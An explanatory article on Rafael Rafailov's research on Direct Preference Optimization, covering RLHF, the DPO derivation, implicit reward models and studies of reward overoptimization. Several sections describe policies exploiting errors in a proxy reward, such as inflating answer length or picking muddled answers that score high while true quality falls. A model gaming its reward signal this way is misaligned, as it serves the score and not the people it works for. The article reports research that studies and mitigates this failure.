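# Rafael Rafailov on Direct Preference Optimization and reward overoptimization

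## Rafailov's work and the problem of training on preferences

Rafael Rafailov is a machine-learning researcher best known for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, including a great deal that nobody wants repeated. If half of all people believe some misconception, a good assistant should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore add a stage of training on human preferences. Before 2023, they usually did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which requires a second model to score responses and a reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the same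 preferences without either. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reported that models trained with DPO and similar methods still get worse when training goes too far, as was already known to happen with RLHF.

Rafailov did this work as a PhD student at Stanford, where his most frequent co-author was Chelsea Finn, a professor who works on robot learning. On his personal page, he lists a Berkeley degree in applied mathematics, statistics and economics, a job as a junior portfolio manager at Goldman Sachs, and two Stanford master's degrees before the doctorate. VentureBeat, covering his October 2025 talk at TED AI San Francisco, described him as a reinforcement learning researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, the startup that former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati co-founded earlier that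 year.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

The dblp computer science bibliography's page *Rafael Rafailov* lists five papers from 2020 to 2022, all written with Finn and all about robots or reinforcement learning from recorded data. Rafailov began publishing on language models only in 2023, and he continued to publish on robotics as well.

Much of the early work was in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn good behavior from a fixed log of past behavior, with no chance to try anything out. Many of these algorithms learn a value function, which estimates how much total reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. To update the estimate for one step, the algorithm needs the value of the action the current policy would take at the next step. If the log contains no example of that action, the data can't determine its value. Some of these unsupported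 estimates come out too high, and the policy drifts toward those actions because it is trained to favor actions with high estimated values. An agent acting in the world would soon get less reward than estimated and revise the estimate, but an offline agent never gets that feedback.

*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), on which Rafailov was third author, addressed this problem by making the estimates deliberately pessimistic. The algorithm fits a model of the environment's dynamics to the log and simulates the current policy inside it. Training then lowers the value estimates for situations and actions that come from the simulation and raises them for those in the log. Earlier methods tried to estimate the dynamics model's uncertainty at each point and subtract a penalty accordingly. Yu and colleagues found such uncertainty estimates unreliable with deep networks and did not use them.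 They showed that the values their method learns are lower bounds on the true ones, and the algorithm had the highest score on nine of twelve simulated-physics tasks from a standard benchmark.

The parallel with language models is close but not exact. RLHF also optimizes against a learned function that is reliable near its training data and much less reliable elsewhere.

### RLHF in three stages

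The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the pretrained model to reproduce high-quality answers to a set of prompts. The resulting model can follow instructions, and it usually serves as the reference model in the later stages, where developers measure how far the model being trained has moved from it.

In the second stage the fine-tuned model produces two responses to each prompt and a person marks the better one. Comparisons of this kind are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each response, and a comparison doesn't supply one. The bridge is an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y₁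 to y₂ depends on the two rewards like this:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. In words, the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives about a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction at all. (DPO's derivation turns on this small fact.)

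The reward model is a network that estimates r. Typically it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing, on average over the comparisons, the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. If the reward model puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, the loss on that comparison is about 0.13. If it puts the preferred response 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13. Training therefore spends most of its effort on the comparisons that the model currently gets wrong.

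The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The language model is now the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. But the score isn't the whole objective. The policy π is chosen to maximize

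E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the average reward of its own responses, minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For each response that the policy produces, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, then average. If training has made some response ten times as likely as it used to be, the log ratio is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.23 from its score.

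β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model even when that means a lower reward, while a small β gives it a large KL budget, meaning that it can move far from the reference model to get a higher score. Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty in the DPO paper. It keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing into giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

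### When the score goes up and the quality goes down

The first of those reasons implies that the reward model isn't accurate everywhere. It is a proxy for human judgment, fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) applies to it as to any proxy. Reward overoptimization occurs when further optimization of the proxy lowers true quality. Practitioners had often seen this happen, but it was hard to measure carefully because true quality meant human opinion, and a precise curve would have needed a very large number of human labels.

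Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

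They optimized in two ways, using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy further; it generates n responses and selects the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the average gold score first rose along with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

One of their examples of this failure used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With the best of 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With the best of 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for individual prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts give smooth curves. In this example, the proxy picked an answer about potholes at 30,000 samples, and the gold score recovered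 to 0.55.

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for those curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, and let R(d) be the gold score, set to zero at the start. Then

- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(a − b d)

with a and b constants to be fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a governs how quickly quality improves at first and b how quickly the improvement wears away. The square root is there because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

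To illustrate the reinforcement learning formula with invented constants, let a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The slope of the curve, a − b log d − b, is zero when log d = a/b − 1 = 2. The gold score therefore peaks at about 0.74 when d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55. Beyond the peak, the gold score falls to about 0.62 at d = 12 and to zero at d = e³, or about 20. The policy is then no better than it was before reinforcement learning, although its proxy score may be high.

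With the same two constants, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 1.5, a KL divergence of 2.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 25 samples. The gain falls to zero at d = 3. Real fits give the two methods different constants, so the exact contrast means little, but in the experiments too, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of how far one method has optimized a policy, but it is poorly suited to comparing different methods.

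The researchers fitted the formulas to data and did not derive them from theory. The best-of-n formula passed a demanding test, since the researchers chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known defect near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. A version without the defect, which uses log(1 + d) in place of log d, extrapolated considerably worse.

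The fitted constants also give some idea of what helps. As the proxy models grew, b shrank, while a hardly changed in reinforcement learning. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Somewhat surprisingly, policy size made little difference to where overoptimization began, and policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

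The explanation Gao and colleagues favor for the downturn resembles the problem discussed with COMBO. As optimization proceeds, the policy's responses move away from those the proxy was trained on, and the link between proxy score and gold score weakens. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy will learn to reward length and will keep rewarding it well past the point where it helps. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues list this shift as one of two prevailing explanations. The other is that a reward model can learn spurious correlations and so favor behavior nobody intended. The length example seems to involve both.

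Gao and colleagues found little evidence that the KL penalty, which exists to limit how far the policy moves, solves this problem. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without an explicit penalty, and when they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A higher penalty made the policy stop sooner but didn't improve quality at a given distance, so its effect was much like ending training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, β can keep a policy from moving past the point where the gold score peaks, but only if someone knows where that point is.

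Fresh labels look more promising. If developers periodically collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k after k equal rounds. This assumes that a and b stay the same between rounds and that the distances add up. The prediction has to fail for large enough k.

The larger reservation is that the gold model is another reward model from the same family as the proxies, so its errors may be more like theirs than a person's would be. The setup also doesn't capture the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. The experiments establish the rise and fall for a proxy measured against a known standard, but the exact constants shouldn't be applied to human judges.

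All of this describes a system with a reward model that can be wrong and a policy that exploits its errors. DPO removes the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so there is no separate proxy score to watch rise while quality falls. In 2023 it wasn't obvious whether this removed the problem or only the means of detecting it. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight decline in performance late in one of their dialogue training runs. At the end of the DPO paper, they asked how reward overoptimization shows up when a model learns directly from preferences, and whether the decline was an instance of it.

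## How Direct Preference Optimization works and what the 2023 paper showed

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. This objective has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for a known reward function without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward function in terms of the policy. According to the paper's note on contributions, Rafailov derived the DPO objective and proved the theoretical results, and Eric Mitchell wrote the first implementation.

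### From a reward to a policy and back

For a prompt x, the policy π should maximize the average, over its own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization. The reward can then go inside the logarithm, because r/β is the log of exp(r/β), and the quantity to minimize becomes the average of

log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. But that expression isn't a probability distribution, since its values over all possible responses don't add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum,

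Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Because Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, only the KL divergence needs to be minimized. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. If β is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. If the reward is 1 higher, the ratio becomes about 22,000 times what it was.

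This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is easy to compute from the probabilities that two language models assign to one response. The second is still out of reach, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, so β log Z(x) cancels:

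P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log [π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π\* and fit it to the comparisons. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The DPO loss is the loss used to train the reward model in RLHF, with the implicit reward, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], in place of the reward model's score. Training is ordinary classification. For each pair of existing responses, the policy and the reference model compute the log-probability of each response, and the policy never has to generate text. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code.

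### What an update does to a pair

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. Each training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

averaged over a batch of pairs. The bracket pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The σ factor in front is a weight. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward puts the rejected response far ahead, one half when the two are level, and close to 0 when the preferred response already leads by a wide margin. (The paper's main text has this right, but the derivation in its appendix has the sign inside σ reversed.)

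The reference model doesn't change during training, so it affects the update only through the weight. Without the weight, training would keep making the rejected response less likely, however unlikely it already was. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline of this kind, called unlikelihood training, and on Reddit posts it produced summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

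Here is one pair with β = 0.1 and invented log-probabilities:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −19 | −21 |
| Difference | 1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a person would choose the preferred response and to a loss of about 0.51. At the start of training, the policy was identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward was zero and the loss was 0.69. Since then, the weight on this pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

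The reference model gave the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one, and training has reversed the order. But the loss can fall without a reversal. If the policy's log-probabilities were −19.5 for the preferred response and −18.5 for the rejected one, the loss would improve to 0.64, but the rejected response would still be more likely. The preferred response becomes more likely only once the loss drops below 0.60. If the reference model had put the rejected response ahead by 20 in log-probability instead of 2, the loss would have to drop below 0.13.

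*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that in practice DPO rarely changes which of two responses a model ranks higher. Many leading models of the time ranked pairs correctly 19 to 59 percentage points less often than a perfectly optimized objective would have allowed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a broader objection on the same fact in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. That seems too strong. As they acknowledge, the optimal RLHF policy also favors a rejected response when the reference model favors it strongly enough. The formula for π\* still describes that policy. They are still right on the practical point that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the policy has come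 to favor the preferred responses, because the loss measures improvement over the reference model.

### "Secretly a reward model"

The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is based on a claim about which reward functions an implicit reward can express. These seem limited at first, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 and rewards have no such constraint.

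Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, not on the response. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because the difference cancels when the probabilities are normalized by Z(x). They prove in Theorem 1 that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π. The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. They also prove that each class contains only one such reward.

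Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, which still differ by 1. Starting from rewards of 6 and 5 leads to the same policy and the same implicit rewards. DPO can therefore match any reward function's differences between responses to the same prompt, at least when the policy can be any distribution.

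A real policy is a network with a limited number of parameters, and changing its probability for one response also changes its probabilities for others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward closest to the true one among those the network can express, and that the choice of closest reward depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

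Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C, so the policy can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People mostly prefer A, so DPO raises θ, and B, the best response, becomes less likely. With β at 2, θ settles near 0.5 and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88, even though every label is sound and the supply of data is unlimited. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ. The example proves that this failure is possible, but it doesn't show how common the failure is in language models, which have billions of parameters instead of one.

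The mismatch can favor either RLHF or DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the best policy each method could reach with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy is flexible enough and the reward model isn't, DPO has the advantage, because RLHF loses information when it fits the reward model.

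Shi and colleagues found a separate disadvantage of DPO when data is limited. In a task they constructed, the reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model fitted to favor such sparse solutions can learn it from n comparisons with an error that shrinks roughly as k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, k log d is about 92, compared with 10,000 for d. Real preferences may not depend on so few features.

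### How well implicit rewards generalize

A DPO-trained model contains an implicit reward function, which researchers can test by checking how often it gives the preferred response in a new pair the higher reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preferences, using language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

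These small differences noticeably affected further training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO in which a reward model labeled new responses from the policy. On a standard test of instruction following, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

An implicit reward model, which is also the model that writes the responses, can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check and hard to find. The implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit one, but it never generated a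 correct route. This is evidence against the idea that implicit reward models do worse because writing a good answer is often harder than recognizing one.

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to wording instead. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, which are words or word fragments. Making one token more likely makes the alternatives less likely, including other ways of saying the same thing.

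To show the effect, they trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, then tested them on reworded responses. Explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit models got only about 2% right. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models were ranking the reworded pairs backwards.

Larger experiments on six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave a more mixed picture:

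| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did better than explicit ones when the models moved from chat to math and code, which the wording explanation alone doesn't predict. Razin and colleagues say that other factors are probably involved. Their theory also assumes that the internal representations stay fixed during training, and its strongest result covers only one-token responses, although the experiments had neither restriction. Their results for familiar chat data conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found no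 real gap there. The evidence does seem solid that a policy's implicit reward can fit its training pairs perfectly and still misjudge the same answers when they are reworded.

Newer results are consistent with this. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model picked the right response 55% of the time, while several explicit reward models scored between 62% and 70%. These models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Researchers still use implicit rewards because they take little compute. They split naturally into a reward for each token, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes using them as fine-grained feedback for reinforcement learning. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) warns that such token-level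 rewards are noisy and often generalize poorly.

### The 2023 experiments

A model that judges other models' responses poorly may still write good ones. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well models wrote responses, using three tasks and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

The first task was to continue a movie review so that it came out positive. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each policy earned for a given KL divergence. They made 22 training runs with different methods and settings and tested the policies every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The researchers tried both a standard version of PPO and one they had tuned further. Since both methods aim at the same optimum, and PPO had a perfect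 reward model when it trained on the classifier's scores, its shortfall there must come from how well it optimized. The result is good evidence that DPO optimizes the objective efficiently on a small, clean problem with GPT-2-large, but it doesn't show that people would like the output.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). At high temperatures, PPO got much worse and DPO declined less. The researchers had hardly tuned β, which they set to 0.5 here and 0.1 by default.

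They also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical fields, to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. Two people judged most of the pairs, so there were only about 150 separate comparisons, and the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points. When GPT-4 judged the same matchup, it preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time if its prompt asked it to value concision and 47% if it didn't. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to people's. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 65% of the time for this matchup.

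The researchers tested whether the summarizers could handle unfamiliar material by giving them news articles without training them further. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate against the original summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on additional unlabeled Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence and asked for more comprehensive study.

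The comparison with PPO is weakest on the third task, dialogue. The researchers wanted to compare the two methods on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, but they could find no setting at which the public PPO model they tried did better than an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. DPO was also the only computationally practical method whose responses beat the dataset's preferred responses when GPT-4 judged them. Those preferred responses were sometimes poor. In one example, the question was what 7 plus 2 is, and the preferred response was "11". The DPO model answered nine but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", and GPT-4 chose 11 as the accurate answer.

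The experiments showed that a much simpler method could compete with the PPO implementations then available to an academic group. They couldn't show that DPO would beat a well-tuned PPO, or that the results would hold for much larger models. Good PPO baselines were scarce when the paper came out in May 2023, and Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. The paper reported strong results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", but by Lambert's account it took others until about the fall to find the data and settings that made DPO work well, with models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

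## Reward overoptimization without a separate reward model

The DPO paper left open whether a model trained directly on preferences can overoptimize. Rafailov and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 and found that such a model can. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. They called all three direct alignment algorithms because each trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

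### Three losses

Write m for the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses in a pair. In the versions that the study used, the methods differ only in how the loss depends on m:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of training on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Always widens it, with less and less force |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Moves it toward 1 from either side |
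| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Widens it up to 1, then leaves it alone |

With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 already represents the 22,000-fold shift in relative probability from the earlier example.

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) originally had no reference model in its loss. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared the two responses' plain log-probabilities and added a term to keep the probability of good example answers high. A later version divides by the reference model's probabilities. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out that this makes it a variant of DPO with a different loss curve.

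IPO (identity preference optimization) came out of a criticism of DPO. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO's loss enforces the KL penalty poorly. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward between them, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. People are rarely unanimous, but if 80% of them prefer a response, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

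RLHF is less exposed to this problem because reward models in practice don't fit such data perfectly, so their rewards stay finite. DPO skips the reward model and loses this accidental restraint. IPO restores some of it by giving the margin a finite target. In an example where the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the same one, DPO's best policy always gives the preferred response, while IPO's gives it 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 0.1. (These figures use the original IPO target, which is half the one in the table.) Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses, not on language models.

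### Win rates rise and then fall

Rafailov and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, 63 combinations in all. Each run made one pass through the data, and the researchers also tested checkpoints along the way. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

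With all three methods, the win rate first rose as the KL divergence grew and then fell. Policies with large KL budgets usually did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse as they kept moving away from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. At the same β, it moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model and degraded least, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

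Model size has a different effect here than in RLHF, where Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped but a larger policy hardly changed where the decline began. In direct alignment, one network is both the policy and the reward model, which may be why its size matters.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fits these win rates. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fits about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't favor the reinforcement learning formula over the quadratic in d.

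The researchers ran each combination once. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a dip in any single curve means little. The same shape appeared across methods and model sizes, which is stronger evidence. It also appeared in a smaller check of DPO and SLiC that used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data. The researchers lacked the resources to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, and they relied on another language model to judge quality.

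Developers can't find the peak by watching the usual training statistics, so they have to generate responses and judge them to know when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response had almost no relationship with the win rate. For IPO, there was a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative.

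*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* reported in 2023 that training models on dialogue preferences with either DPO or IPO lowered their scores on a commonsense test and two mathematics tests. A model can apparently lose skills that the preference comparisons don't cover, even when the loss has a finite target, as IPO's does.

### Longer and longer answers

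One easily measured problem is answer length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in their training data. Preferred answers in that data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 in the dialogue set.

To counter length bias, "Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization" subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward before deriving the loss. The result is the DPO loss with an extra term added to the margin, equal to α times the difference in length between the preferred and rejected responses. When the preferred response is longer, this term attributes part of the preference to length, so the pair has less effect on the policy.

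In a dialogue run with β at 0.1, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of the epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. After that, only length and KL divergence increased. The corrected version improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, less than 40% of its KL divergence, and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO peaked so early on dialogue in the 2023 experiments because the model quickly learned to write at length, which the GPT-4 judge favors, and then failed to learn subtler things.

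But the correction doesn't prevent overoptimization in general. When Rafailov and colleagues applied it to summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. At small KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. They also found that implicit rewards correlated most strongly with length in small models and under small KL budgets, and they suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies on the simplest features.

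Park and colleagues found that length explained little or none of the variation in the implicit reward on answers from the dataset, but 30% to 46% on answers that the DPO model wrote itself. Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with SLiC in 2023. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer. Length stabilized when they instead used the fine-tuned model's own summaries, ranked by a separate model. Both results suggest that the length bias appears on answers outside the training data.

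### How probability leaves the data

Another possible explanation is overfitting. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO fits its training set too closely, whereas reward overoptimization in the strict sense requires a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses. Overfitting probably contributes, but it is an incomplete explanation because many runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before training had repeated any comparison.

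Rafailov and colleagues point instead to the fact that the loss depends only on differences within pairs, so it does not determine the probability of either response. In the earlier pair, the reference log-probabilities were −20 for the preferred response and −18 for the rejected one, and β was 0.1. The policy with log-probabilities of −19 and −21 had a margin of 0.4. A policy with −24 and −26 has the same margin, since 0.1 × (−4 + 8) = 0.4, and therefore the same loss, but it gives the preferred response only about 1/55 of the probability that the reference model gave it.

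Probabilities must sum to 1, so any probability the two responses in a pair lose goes to other responses, and the training loss on that pair doesn't determine which ones. A single long response has little probability to lose, since a log-probability of −20 is about two in a billion. The shift matters because a network that makes one response less likely usually makes similar text less likely too.

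RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates, so a response that has become far too likely will be sampled and penalized. Offline methods such as DPO, IPO and SLiC lack this check because they compute their losses only on the recorded pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place all three in one family of losses and show that their regularization differs from RLHF's KL penalty.

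The 2024 study makes the point with one prompt, three responses and two contradictory comparisons. One favors y₁ over y₂ and the other favors y₂ over y₁. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy this, but so do (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which put nearly everything on a response that nobody has judged. (The study lists (0, 0, 1) itself, where the log ratios are undefined, but a policy can come as close to it as one likes.)

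Proposition 1 in the study generalizes the example. It gives two conditions under which infinitely many policies minimize the loss while putting probability on out-of-distribution responses:

- Every prompt has at least one possible response that isn't in the data.
- Some change to the log-probabilities of responses in the data leaves every within-pair difference the same.

The first condition almost always holds. Rafailov and colleagues describe the second as harder to meet and offer contradictory preferences as one way to meet it. But lowering both members of a pair by the same amount already meets it, as the policy with −24 and −26 shows. (If a response appears in several pairs, all the responses connected to it have to move together.)

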